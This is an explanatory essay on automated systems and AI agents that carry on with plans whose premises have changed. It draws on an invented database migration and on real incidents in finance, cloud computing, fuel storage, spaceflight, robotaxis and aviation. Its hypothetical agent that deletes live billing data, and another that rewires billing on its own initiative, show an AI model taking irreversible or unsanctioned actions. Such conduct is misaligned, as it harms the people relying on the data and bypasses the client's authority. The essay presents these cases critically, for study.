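# When automated systems keep following a plan that circumstances have overtaken

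## What does it mean for an approved plan to go stale?

People often approve an automated system's actions some time before it takes them. A flight crew enters a route before take-off. On Monday, a company's technical staff approve a change that a program will make to their computers at the weekend. The facts can change between the approval and the action, and a system that carries on regardless may do exactly what somebody asked for and still cause harm. Researchers first studied this error in control rooms, cockpits and armies. It now also concerns AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out long series of steps on a person's behalf.

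The *principal* is the person or organisation that the system acts for and that approves its plan. A *plan* is an ordered set of steps toward a goal. *Approval* is the principal's permission to carry out those steps, which the system acts on some time after the principal gives it. A *premise* is a fact that must hold for the plan to work or for the approval to make sense. Most premises are never written down, because nobody can list everything that has to remain true.

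A *stale plan* is one with at least one premise that was true, or reasonably believed, at approval and is now false. Many changes leave a plan sound because they affect none of its premises. A plan that rested on a belief nobody had reason to hold was bad from the start. In *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems*, Shattuck and Woods (2000) describe a supervisor who orders procedure P for time T, expecting the system to be in state S1. When T arrives, the system is in state S2, and P may not apply.

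How much a stale plan matters depends on what one takes a plan to be. *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985) describes a view then common in cognitive science, that plans come before action and prescribe it at any level of detail. The rival view treats a plan as a resource that people draw on while they work out what to do. A person with a checklist can usually manage when the list is incomplete, because they supply whatever it leaves out. A script has no one to fill those gaps, so anything its designers failed to foresee goes unnoticed unless they also built in some means of checking.

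### The database move

Consider an invented case. On Monday a client approves the move of a database to a new server, for Friday. An automated agent will carry it out in four steps:

1. Stop writes to the old database.
2. Copy the data to the new one.
3. Redirect the application to the new one.
4. Delete the old database.

On Monday, only one application uses the database, so stopping writes means stopping that application's writes, and copying the data means copying its tables. On Wednesday, another team, unaware of the move, connects the billing system to the old database, and billing starts storing its records there. On Friday, every step will still run without an error, but the last will destroy the only copy of the live billing data.

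The plan assumed that only the application depended on the old database, and on Wednesday that stopped being true. Nobody had written the assumption down, because on Monday it was too obvious to mention. The agent could still carry out three of the four steps on Friday without hurting anyone, by stopping the application's writes, copying its tables and redirecting it. Only the deletion requires that nothing else use the old database, and it can't be undone.

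### Three ways to go stale

A step may become impossible. If the new server's disk fills up on Thursday, the copy fails on Friday and the agent receives an error. This is the easiest kind of staleness to detect, provided the agent stops before deleting the original.

The steps may also all work and no longer reach the goal. The billing case belongs here. The client wanted the application on a new server with no loss of live data, and four successful steps now end in exactly that loss. Since no command fails, the agent can discover the trouble only by looking at something the plan never told it to look at, in this case the list of systems connected to the old database. (Goal regression, which works backwards from the goal through the remaining steps, is one way of finding out which facts to look at.)

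A plan can also go stale because the principal no longer wants the goal, even if the steps would still reach it. Suppose that billing never touches the old database, but on Thursday the client agrees to sell the application to a buyer who wants it left where it is. Nothing about the two servers has changed since Monday, so the agent can't discover the client's decision by inspecting them. It can learn of the decision only from the client or from a record of what the client has decided since.

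Whether a plan has missed its goal or reached an unwanted one depends on how fully somebody stated the goal. If the client's instruction was only "move the application and remove the old database", the plan still reaches its stated goal on Friday, and one could argue that the billing case is one of an unwanted goal. It is more useful to sort cases by what changed, because the practical purpose of sorting them is to identify where the agent would have had to look. The use of the database changed between Monday and Friday, while the client's wishes, including the unspoken wish not to lose live data, stayed the same. The agent would therefore have had to check how the database was being used.

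### Wiener's literal-minded machine

An agent that halts on errors has some protection against impossible steps but none against a missed or unwanted goal. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), warned about such machines in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, first published in 1950. He wrote that a decision-making machine that cannot learn "will be completely literal-minded", and that people should not let it decide their conduct unless they have first examined the laws of its action and know that they can accept the principles behind it. He compared the danger to W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a father wishes on a talisman for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death at work.

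In that book, Wiener described machines as literal-minded only if they could not learn. He worried that machines that could learn might make decisions people would not have made or would not accept. By the time of *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), he expected automation that learns to also be as literal as magic, which grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for".

*God & Golem, Inc.* also retells Goethe's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, which illustrates staleness much better than the monkey's paw, where the father's wish was badly put from the start. A boy orders an enchanted broom to fill a water barrel. The order is a good one until the barrel is full, but the broom keeps fetching water, and the boy, who has forgotten the words that stop it, nearly drowns. Wiener explains that people mostly get what they want through feedback. They compare their progress with what they expected,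 and turn back in time if the two differ. Nobody can do this with a machine that can't be inspected until it has finished, so its designers must foresee every step instead of planning up to a point and then reconsidering.

Each command the agent runs in the database move returns a success or a failure. This feedback shows whether the steps worked but not whether the plan's premises still held, so a run without errors on Friday is no evidence that the plan was still right.

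David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University who studies how people and automated systems work together, has restated Wiener's warning in terms that fit stale plans more closely. Dekker and Woods (2024), in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, describe literal-minded automation as a system that cannot tell whether "its model of the world is the world it is actually in". When the two differ, the system does what would be right in the world it models, which may do damage in the actual one. Woods (2025), in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, applies the same description to AI agents and argues that the consequences of such a mismatch grow as agents gain capability and authority.

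Woods dates this idea to Wiener in 1950, which is fair in spirit, but Woods's restatement puts the fault in a different place. Wiener's passages about the talisman describe a gap between the words of a request and the intention behind it, while Woods describes a gap between a model and the world. A stale plan shows how the second gap can cause the first. On Monday, "delete the old database" expressed what the client intended. By Friday, circumstances have changed and the same words no longer express that intention.

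The human may share the machine's error. A diagram in Woods's slides shows that the machine's model, the changing world, and the human's own picture of both can all differ. In the database move, the client is as out of date as the agent. If the agent sent a message on Friday morning that read only "ready to proceed?", the client would very likely answer yes.

### Two opposite errors

*Underadaptation* is continuing with a plan after events have made it wrong, such as deleting the old database on Friday. *Overadaptation* is departing from a plan without good reason, or without regard to the purposes and constraints behind it. An agent that called off the move because a harmless monitoring tool had connected to the database would be overadapting. So would an agent that discovered the billing connection and, on its own initiative, rewired the billing system to the new server in the middle of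 a payment run. The second agent was right that the plan had gone stale, but its response was reckless.

Both errors are familiar from human work. Shattuck and Woods trace them to a 1987 study of nuclear power plants by Woods, O'Brien and Hanes, which distinguished "Type A" problems, where operators followed the rules by rote although circumstances called for something else, from "Type B" problems, where operators adapted but lacked the knowledge or guidance to do it well. Woods and Shattuck (2000) presented the pair as a double bind in *Distant Supervision–Local Action Given the Potential for Surprise*, a paper on supervising people at a distance. Dekker (2003) explains in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* that an operator risks an accident either by sticking to the procedure when the signs point elsewhere or by departing from it without full knowledge of the situation. The operator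 is then blamed for inflexibility in the first case and for disobedience in the second.

The usual response to an accident is to demand stricter compliance, but Dekker argues that this makes it harder for people to adapt when they need to, because under pressure to comply they ask for more evidence before departing from the procedure. Situations that call for adaptation often leave little time to gather that evidence, as when fire spread through an airliner off Halifax in 1998 while its captain insisted on working through the checklists.

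Suppose an agent departs from its plan whenever the evidence of trouble exceeds some level *c*, like an alarm with an adjustable threshold. Raising *c* makes the agent depart less often from both sound and stale plans, because it cannot directly see which kind it has. As an invented example, an agent might run 1,000 approved plans, 50 of which go stale.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
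| Stale plans the agent carries through (of 50) | 5 | 30 |
| Sound plans the agent departs from (of 950) | 95 | 10 |

The high threshold prevents 85 needless departures from plans but lets 25 more stale plans run to the end. It is the better setting only if completing a stale plan does less than 3.4 times as much harm as a needless departure (85 divided by 25). That condition seems very unlikely to hold when a needless departure causes a day's delay and a stale plan destroys billing records. It might hold for a plan whose steps are all easy to undo.

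Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, an agent needs better evidence or better judgement about the evidence it has. Dekker reaches the same conclusion about people, arguing that organisations should find out why practice departs from procedure and train people in when and how to adapt. Giving people freedom to adapt without the skill to do it well leads to more failed adaptations. The threshold governs only whether an agent departs from its plan, so an agent can depart at the right moment and still choose a bad alternative.

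Dekker supports his argument with examples but gives no measured rates. He rightly objects to studies that look only at accidents and find broken rules behind them, since people may break rules about as often on uneventful days. His own examples of fatal rule-following also come from accidents, so the same caution applies to them. They show that both errors happen, but not which is more common.

Some research has measured how well people adapt when they have leeway and know the purpose of their orders. Shattuck and Woods ran a simulation with four US Army battalions. Each battalion commander issued a written order with a statement of intent, and four company commanders in each battalion drew up their own plans from it. The researchers then presented every company commander with two surprises. In one, the unit could not carry out its assigned mission but could still serve the battalion's larger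 objective. In the other, the unit succeeded beyond expectation and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders had said beforehand what responses they would expect, and they later judged their subordinates' answers on video.

The superior commanders counted 17 of the company commanders' 32 answers as matches. Shattuck and Woods excluded three that agreed only by coincidence and three that differed in substance although the superior had accepted them, which left 11, or 34 per cent. The sample is small, the stricter figure depends on the researchers' own judgement about which matches to exclude, and a mismatch does not prove that the company commander's idea was worse. Even so, trained officers with an explicit statement of purpose matched their superior only about half the time on the lenient count.

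Those who succeeded began by establishing where friendly and enemy forces now stood, referred to the statement of intent, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. Those who failed generally did not mention the intent. A few would not act until somebody gave them more information. Others kept to their assigned mission when a major event on an adjacent part of the battlefield put the larger goal at risk, much as the agent in the database move would continue to its fourth step after another team's change.

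## What has happened when machines carried on with an outdated plan?

The database move is a made-up example, but investigators have documented similar failures in real systems. The five described here come from finance, cloud computing, fuel storage, spaceflight and driverless taxis. Investigators write such reports only after something has gone wrong, so these cases show how a machine can fail to detect that a premise of its plan no longer holds, but not how often this happens.

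A machine can fail in several ways to detect that the premise of its plan no longer holds. Its designers may have given it no representation of the premise, so no evidence can change what it does. It may check the premise too early. It may also check at the right time but get the wrong answer, because the evidence is false or its software discards true evidence.

| Case | Fact that had to hold | Where detection broke down |
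|---|---|---|
| Sell algorithm, 2010 | Enough buyers wanted the contracts | The algorithm took no account of price |
| AWS outage, 2025 | The plan in hand was newer than the one in force | The only check came before a long delay |
| Buncefield, 2005 | The tank had room for more petrol | The gauge stuck and the backup switch did not work |
| ispace lander, 2023 | The ground lay where the software expected it | The software rejected a correct reading |
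| Cruise robotaxi, 2023 | Nobody was under the car | The software put the pedestrian in the wrong place |

### The sell algorithm of May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes, an event known as the Flash Crash. According to *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a report by staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts at 2:32 that afternoon. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and their value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company was selling them as a hedge against a fall in the shares it already held.

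The company left the selling to an algorithm. Each minute, the algorithm aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume the market had traded in the minute before. It had no minimum price or duration for the sale.

Tying sales to volume makes sense on most days. When many people are trading, one seller's orders are a small part of the total and should not move the price much. The plan's premise was that heavy trading meant many people wanted to buy. But that afternoon, high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought contracts in the first minutes and then sold them on, often to one another. The same contracts changed hands repeatedly, which raised the volume without bringing in anyone who wanted to keep them. The algorithm counted these trades like any others and sold faster.

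To sell 75,000 contracts at 9 per cent of volume, the algorithm needed the market to trade about 833,000. That would take more than four and a half hours at 3,000 contracts a minute, but only 21 minutes at 40,000 a minute. The CFTC and SEC staff found that the sale took about 20 minutes.

Evidence of a problem was easy to get, since the price was falling in the same market where the algorithm was trading. But nobody had designed the algorithm to use the price in deciding whether to sell. More frequent checks would not have helped, because the algorithm already updated its figures every minute and the price was not one of them.

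The damage spread from futures to individual shares. The regulators' staff counted more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices at least 60 per cent higher or lower than shortly before.

Commentators disagree about how much of this the algorithm caused. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote in his statement *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit". Bad economic news from Europe had unsettled the markets all day, and sellers were already struggling to find buyers by mid-afternoon. The economist Pete Kyle argues in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that high-frequency traders, whom many people suspected, held too few contracts to have caused or prevented the crash. In his account, they softened the fall at first by buying, then made it worse by selling what they had bought, and their trading volume sped up the algorithm.

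The algorithm did only about a tenth of the trading, as it was designed to. Its effect was larger than that share suggests, because it only sold and would accept any price, while many of the other trades just passed contracts back and forth. The evidence supports the claim that the algorithm helped trigger and speed up a crash in an already fragile market, but not that it would have caused one on an ordinary day.

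The fragility also makes this an imperfect example of a stale plan. Kyle points out that earlier price falls had used up many of the standing offers to buy by the time the sale began. The plan's premise was therefore doubtful when the plan was approved, and it became plainly false during the sale, partly because of the sale.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

A plan used by Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing over the internet, fits the definition much better. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025, programs could no longer find DynamoDB, an AWS database service, in the Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how this happened.

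Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's directory, which translates names into the numerical addresses of machines. The machines that handle DynamoDB's traffic change all the time, so AWS had automated updates to the directory entries. A program called the DNS Planner regularly produced a new plan listing the machines that should receive traffic and each one's share. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, ran independently in separate locations. Each picked up the latest plan and applied it to the service's directory entries one by one. Before starting, an Enactor checked once that its plan was newer than the last one applied.

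On that night, the events ran in this order:

1. One Enactor made its check, began applying its plan and ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile the Planner issued many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied one of them to every entry.
3. The delayed Enactor reached the main entry for the region and overwrote the newer plan with its own.
4. The faster Enactor, having finished its round, started a clean-up that deleted plans much older than the one it had just applied. These included the plan that the delayed Enactor had just put in place.

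The main entry was now empty. Deleting the active plan also prevented any Enactor from applying another one, so engineers had to repair the system by hand.

AWS had designed the check to prevent Enactors from applying old plans. The delayed Enactor's check gave the correct result, but that result went out of date while the Enactor was still applying its plan. The time between checking an action and carrying it out is the *check-to-use gap*. This gap was normally short, but here it lasted long enough for several newer plans to appear. (A later section covers the usual remedy, which is to check at the moment of action.) AWS did protect each update with a transaction, an operation that either takes effect completely or not at all. This kept two Enactors from leaving an entry with a mixture of two plans, but it didn't stop an outdated plan from replacing a current one.

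The clean-up relied on its own assumption, that nobody was still using a plan so many generations old. This is nearly always true, and the last step of the database move relied on it too. In both cases, a deletion did the most harm. An outdated list of machines would probably have kept much of the traffic moving for a while, but the empty list stopped all of it.

AWS engineers found the cause by 12:38 a.m. and had restored the directory by 2:25 a.m., and customers could connect again by 2:40. But the event lasted until 2:20 that afternoon, about fourteen and a half hours after it began. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the system that launches new virtual servers had lost contact with the physical machines it managed. When it tried to reconnect to all of them at once, the attempts took so long that they timed out before finishing.

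Later that morning, an automated health check began testing new servers before their network settings had reached them. It failed healthy servers and took them out of service, then put them back when they passed the next test. Engineers switched off the automatic removals at 9:36 a.m. In this part of the outage, the company's automation overadapted, because it changed course in response to a condition that would have passed by itself.

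The effects reached well beyond Amazon. heise online's *AWS Outage* mentions that the messaging service Signal was crippled for hours. AWS turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the fault and add protection against incorrect plans.

### The Buncefield fuel depot in 2005

If the Enactor had repeated its check, it would have detected that its plan was outdated. Repeated checks would not have helped at Buncefield, a fuel depot in Hemel Hempstead, north of London, because the gauge would have given the same false reading each time.

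At 6:50 p.m. on Saturday 10 December 2005, petrol from a pipeline began to flow into the depot's Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres. The plan was to stop before the tank was full, which assumed there was still room. *Buncefield*, a report by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major accident hazards in Britain, describes two devices that should have detected when there no longer was. The first was a gauge that measured the petrol level and set off three alarms in turn as it rose. The second was an independent switch, set above the alarm levels, which was meant to close the pipeline valves automatically.

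At 3:05 a.m. the gauge stuck. Its reading stayed below all three alarm levels while the petrol kept rising, so no alarm sounded, and the control room staff relied on the alarms to tell them when to act. The switch did not work either. Its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position, but the firm that installed the switch had not fitted one, apparently because it thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering.

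Petrol began to spill from vents in the tank's roof at 5:37 a.m. and formed a cloud of vapour about 360 metres across. Someone pressed the fire alarm at 6:01, which started a water pump, and the cloud exploded almost immediately, probably ignited by a spark from the pump. By then more than 250,000 litres had escaped. The explosion and fire injured over 40 people but killed nobody. The fire engulfed more than 20 tanks and burned for five days. Occupational Health & Safety's *Buncefield Report Faults PSM Failures* (2011) puts the damage at more than $1.6 billion, which made it Britain's most expensive industrial disaster. According to *Buncefield response*, a page by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, courts convicted five companies and ordered them to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs.

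The order to fill the tank at Buncefield was a good one when the delivery began, and carrying it out made it wrong, as with the water barrel in *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*. In that respect Buncefield is an ordinary case of a stale plan. But the belief that the safety devices would stop the filling was already doubtful when the delivery began. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, so anyone who had kept a proper record of its faults would have had little reason to rely on it.

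A gauge reading that stays flat while a pipeline is filling the tank must be wrong, unless petrol is leaving as fast as it arrives. The pipeline carried 550 cubic metres an hour until shortly before the explosion, when the flow rose to 900. If all of it went into Tank 912 and none came out, about 1.4 million litres, nearly a quarter of the tank's capacity, entered in the two and a half hours between the gauge sticking and the tank overflowing. But the supervisors had no access to the pipeline's monitoring system, and nobody told them that the flow had increased.

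Software could have compared the gauge reading with the flow for the staff. The COMAH Competent Authority found that later versions of the gauging system could sound an alarm when the measured level did not agree with the filling data. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reports instead that the depot's system already had such a function, but that staff had apparently not set it up correctly for Tank 912 that night. In either case, no software was checking the gauge against the flow as the tank filled.

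### The ispace lunar lander of April 2023

One lesson of Buncefield is that software should question a sensor whose readings make no sense, but doing so can also cause a failure. The Japanese company ispace lost a lunar lander because its software questioned a sensor in this way.

The HAKUTO-R Mission 1 lander was due to touch down near the Moon's Atlas crater on 26 April 2023. It was supposed to slow down in stages and land upright at less than one metre a second. ispace (2023) found from the flight data that the lander completed this sequence correctly, but about 5 kilometres above the ground, while it estimated its altitude as zero. According to ispace, it kept descending slowly after the scheduled landing time until it ran out of fuel, and then fell.

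When the lander crossed the rim of a crater, the ground beneath it dropped by about 3 kilometres, so the altitude that its sensors measured rose sharply. The measurement differed from an estimate that engineers had set in advance by more than the software allowed, so the software treated the sensor as faulty. In the company's words, as quoted by Digital Trends, "thereafter the altitude data measured by the sensor was intercepted". Mehta explains in *Moon Monday #129*, a newsletter on lunar exploration, that the laser rangefinder was working correctly and that the software's filter was meant to keep the lander's motion stable if hardware failed.

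Such a filter is reliable only if its assumptions about the ground are correct. In an invented example, a rangefinder has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during the descent in a way that produces a false jump of 3 kilometres. Over a flat plain, where the chance of a real jump that size might be one in a million, a jump is about a thousand times more likely to be a fault than a cliff. On a route that definitely crosses a 3-kilometre cliff, a working sensor is certain to show the jump, so the odds are about a thousand to one that the reading is correct. How to interpret the same reading therefore depends on the route, which ispace had changed.

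SpacePolicyOnline's *Japanese Lunar Lander Hakuto-R M1 Failed Due to Software Error* quotes the company's explanation. The company chose a different landing site in February 2021, and its many pre-flight simulations did not adequately include the terrain on the lander's route there.

This makes the case an outdated plan only in a loose sense, because nothing on the Moon changed during the mission and the plan was already wrong when the lander left Earth. If the software and its tests count as part of a longer plan, then a premise about the terrain may well have been reasonable until February 2021 and false afterwards. On that reading, the plan became outdated more than two years before the landing, while the lander was still on Earth, and the engineers who could have rerun the simulations over the new route were best placed to notice.

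The software might still have recovered in flight if it had not permanently rejected the sensor's readings. A broken rangefinder is likely to produce erratic or frozen values, whereas a working one would have kept reporting altitudes that fell smoothly as the lander descended. Continuing to compare those altitudes with the lander's speed would have provided grounds to accept them again.

The crash destroyed the lander and its cargo, including a 10-kilogram rover from the United Arab Emirates and a second rover the size of a baseball. A NASA spacecraft in lunar orbit later photographed at least four prominent pieces of debris.

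Together with Buncefield, this case shows that a rule about how far to trust a sensor isn't enough. A filter strict enough to reject readings from a stuck gauge may also reject an accurate reading of a cliff. Both systems needed a separate source of information to distinguish a faulty reading from a surprising but accurate one. For the tank, this was the flow in the pipeline, and for the lander, it was a map of the ground along its route.

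### The Cruise robotaxi of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

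The plan was a general rule Cruise had built into its software long before. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision the car would often pull over out of traffic and otherwise stay where it was. The choice depended on what the car had hit, which part of the car was involved and how severe the collision seemed. Pulling over was meant to be safer, since a car stopped in traffic is a hazard.

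Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why the software had chosen to pull over, and Cruise (2024) filed the analysis with a California regulator. Exponent traced the choice to two errors. Just before the impact, the car's lidar, which measures distances with laser light, detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore wrongly placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision, which called for pulling over. A frontal collision would have called for an emergency stop.

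The other error was in the map. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to end, but a mislabelled lane edge led the software to treat the spot as unacceptable. If either the collision or the lane edge had been identified correctly, the car would probably not have moved.

The taxi's sensors had recorded a good deal of evidence against the decision. One camera captured the first collision, 2.9 seconds before the taxi's own. Another, on the left side, showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time she was under the car. The software briefly detected her legs but did not identify or track them. About two seconds after the taxi started moving again, its left front wheel began to spin because her body was resisting the car's motion.

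In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Philip Koopman, who studies automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, says the car behaved as though it had forgotten that a pedestrian was nearby. He argues that it had enough recent information to suggest that it had hit someone and then lost track of her. He thinks it should at least have waited for a remote operator's permission before moving.

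Exponent put more weight on the wrong position than on the failure to recognise her. The software treated anything that was not a vehicle as a person who might be hurt, so losing the label "pedestrian" made no difference to what the car did after the impact. The two accounts are compatible. Exponent explains why the software chose the wrong response from the options it had, while Koopman identifies an option it lacked, which was to stay still when a person had disappeared from view at close range.

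Of the five cases, this one fits the definition of a stale plan least well. The software misread the scene, so the premise that nobody was under the car was already false when it chose to pull over, and nothing changed in the twentieth of a second between stopping and moving. The case is still relevant because the manoeuvre lasted about seven seconds, and for most of that time the incoming evidence against it had no effect.

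*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) records that the woman survived with severe injuries. California suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars on 24 October, and the company recalled the software in all 950 of its cars. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It later cut 24 per cent of its workforce. The software error was not the only cause, because regulators also accused Cruise of failing to tell them about the dragging.

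The car finally stopped because of a routine check, unrelated to pedestrians, that compared the rotation of its wheels. At 5.8 seconds after the impact, the left rear wheel was far enough out of step with the others to make the car slow to a halt. Without that check, Koopman notes, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. The check could not identify what was wrong, but it did not depend on the software's reconstruction of the collision, so the errors in that reconstruction could not affect it.

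## Why do the people supervising a machine often fail to notice?

Staff were on duty in the Buncefield control room throughout the night that Tank 912 overflowed. Many organisations rely on this arrangement, in which a machine carries out a plan and a person steps in if the plan goes wrong. The person may not know what the machine is doing because its displays show too little, or may have good evidence that the plan has gone wrong and carry on with it anyway. Better displays help with the first problem but may do nothing for the second. Most of the evidence about these failures comes from aviation, where airlines record flights in detail and investigators publish their findings.

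### Automation surprises

An *automation surprise* occurs when an automated system does something its operator did not expect or fails to do something the operator expected. Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings set out the idea in a 1997 chapter on cockpits. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) explains how such a surprise develops.

The problem begins when the crew's expectations of the system stop matching what it will do. This often happens because of the system's *mode*, the setting that determines how it responds to inputs. A pilot may enter an instruction that would be right in a different mode, or the system may change mode by itself when the aircraft reaches a target or a safety limit. Nothing looks wrong until some time later, when the aircraft flies past the point where it should have started down, or through the altitude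 where it should have levelled off.

Crews usually discover the mismatch late, from the aircraft's behaviour rather than the displays. The delay uses up time they may need. An aircraft that descends through its intended altitude at 1,500 feet a minute is 250 feet too low ten seconds later.

According to Woods and Sarter, an automated system is most likely to surprise its operator when it acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the operator does not fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Any machine carrying out a plan approved in advance acts without a recent instruction, so the supervisor's chances of noticing a problem depend on their knowledge of the machine and the feedback it gives.

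Feedback can be weak even when the data are on display. Cockpits of the period showed the current mode as a short label among many others, and one pilot told Woods and Sarter that "changes can always sneak in unless you stare at it". Woods and Sarter use *observability* to mean how much work it takes to extract meaning from the available data. A display has good observability if it helps people notice things they were not looking for, which someone supervising an outdated plan needs to do.

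### What pilots knew about their automation

Woods and Sarter drew partly on their own simulator research. In one experiment, 20 airline pilots each flew an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 trainer. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in airline service and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits. The other six were finishing their training. An instructor played the other pilot and air traffic control, while an observer recorded each pilot's actions. During quiet periods, the researchers asked the pilots what the automation would do in various situations.

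Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had any trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route, but more had trouble when the flight departed from routine. Before the flight, the researchers asked each pilot how they would abandon the take-off at 40 knots. At that speed the autothrottle, which controls engine power, is advancing the throttles to take-off power. If the pilot pulls them back by hand, the autothrottle pushes them forward again unless the pilot also disconnects it. Sixteen pilots left out that step, so the autothrottle would have continued the take-off after they tried to abandon it.

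Late in the flight, the researchers switched off the simulated radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The cockpit display marked the loss only by removing some indications. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at that instrument. The researchers also asked the pilots how to leave the automatic approach mode once it had locked on to the signal, as a pilot might have to do quickly to avoid another aircraft. Three pilots knew all three ways, and seven knew none.

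The experienced pilots did markedly better than the trainees on only three tasks. Ordinary flights had apparently given them few chances to find out what they did not know. But this was a small group of volunteers, and in several of the tests they described what they would do rather than doing it. Two of those who had omitted the autothrottle suggested they would hold the throttles back by hand, which might have worked.

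Johnson and Pritchett (1995), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, tested detection more directly by having 12 airline pilots fly simulated landing approaches in a mode that holds a chosen angle of descent. During one approach, an experimenter triggered a different mode, which holds a chosen rate of descent, and the aircraft began to sink rapidly below its intended path. Ten of the 12 pilots did not notice the high descent rate before the aircraft was well off the path. They were monitoring the approach at the time, so general inattention is a poor explanation.

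### Norman's case for better feedback

One response to such results is to automate less. Bainbridge (1983) had already argued that automating an industrial process may increase the problems with the human operator instead of eliminating them. Designers automate the routine work and leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. The operator then gets less practice and knows less about the current state of the process, but has to take over when the work is hardest.

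In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist then at the University of California, San Diego, accepts much of this diagnosis but rejects the conclusion. He argues that automation causes trouble because it gives people inadequate feedback, and that the remedy may be more capable automation.

In 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 slowly lost power from its outer right engine. The autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust until it reached its limit. By then the crew had too little time to work out the cause, and the aircraft rolled and fell 31,500 feet before they recovered it. In 1987, a captain reported another case to NASA, in which fuel was leaking from one wing and the autopilot kept the aircraft level by gradually turning the control wheel. The crew found the leak because the second officer mentioned an odd fuel reading, although he did not know what it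 meant.

Norman then asks what would have happened if the captain had handed control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. To the captain, the flying is automated either way. But an autopilot makes its corrections silently, while a first officer who had to hold the wheel further and further over would almost certainly have mentioned it, and somebody would have looked for the reason.

Designers leave out reports of an autopilot's corrections because their job is to keep the aircraft level, and the autopilot can do that without reporting what it does. Pilots need the reports only when something unexpected happens.

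The strongest objection to Norman is that the crews did have some feedback, because the autopilot moved the control wheel and anyone in the cockpit could have seen it. Norman replies that people notice this too rarely for it to count. He took part in an informal NASA simulator re-enactment of the fuel leak, in which the second officer missed the position of the wheel even though he had read the report of the original incident.

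Adding an alarm for each possible fault would not solve the problem either. An alarm with a fixed threshold tends to sound too early or too late, and a cockpit full of alarms distracts the crew when they are busiest. Norman admits he does not know how to build a machine that comments as usefully as a good colleague. A programmer could easily write a warning for excessive wheel movement, but the next fault would involve some other system. Woods and Sarter propose displays that draw attention to changes, let a pilot spot an abnormal pattern at a glance, and show what should happen next and when, so that the pilot can notice if it doesn't.

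Norman's comparison of the autopilot with a first officer was a thought experiment that he still planned to test formally. It makes a good case that silence delays discovery, but he also assumed that a crew told of the trouble would understand it and respond correctly.

### Two crashes on approach

Investigators of two later accidents found that the automation was carrying out one phase of flight while the aircraft was in another.

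| Flight | Phase the automation was acting on | Phase the aircraft was in |
|---|---|---|
| China Airlines 140, Nagoya, 1994 | Abandoning the landing and climbing away | Final approach |
| Turkish Airlines 1951, Amsterdam, 2009 | The last moments before touchdown | Approach, at nearly 2,000 feet |

On 26 April 1994, the first officer of China Airlines flight 140 was flying an Airbus A300 towards the runway at Nagoya, Japan, when he accidentally triggered the lever that commands a *go-around*, in which an aircraft abandons its landing and climbs away. The crew still wanted to land, but when they then engaged the autopilot, it followed the go-around command.

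The first officer pushed the control column forward to bring the nose down. In that mode, pushing the column did not disconnect the autopilot, which countered him by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the large adjustable surface at the tail, to bring the nose up. For a while the two inputs roughly cancelled out, so the aircraft's path showed little of how far the stabiliser had moved. When the captain took over and decided to abandon the landing, the stabiliser was close to its nose-up limit, and the increase in engine power raised the nose further. The aircraft climbed steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

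Japan's accident investigators found that the aircraft had no warning to alert the crew directly to the stabiliser's abnormal position. This supports Norman, except that the crew did know which mode they were in, because the captain had noticed the go-around mode and told the first officer. They did not know what the autopilot would do if they pushed against it, so a clearer mode label would probably not have saved them. They needed to see the stabiliser working against them, or to have learned beforehand that it would. The go-around was also not strictly a stale plan, since nobody had ever wanted it.

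On 25 February 2009, a faulty instrument on a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 approaching Amsterdam showed a height of minus 8 feet while the aircraft was still nearly 2,000 feet up. The autothrottle used that reading and cut the engines to idle, as it would just before touchdown. As the speed fell, the autopilot raised the nose to stay on the path to the runway. The stall warning activated at about 460 feet. The crew could not recover in time, and nine of the 135 people on board died when the aircraft hit a field short of the runway.

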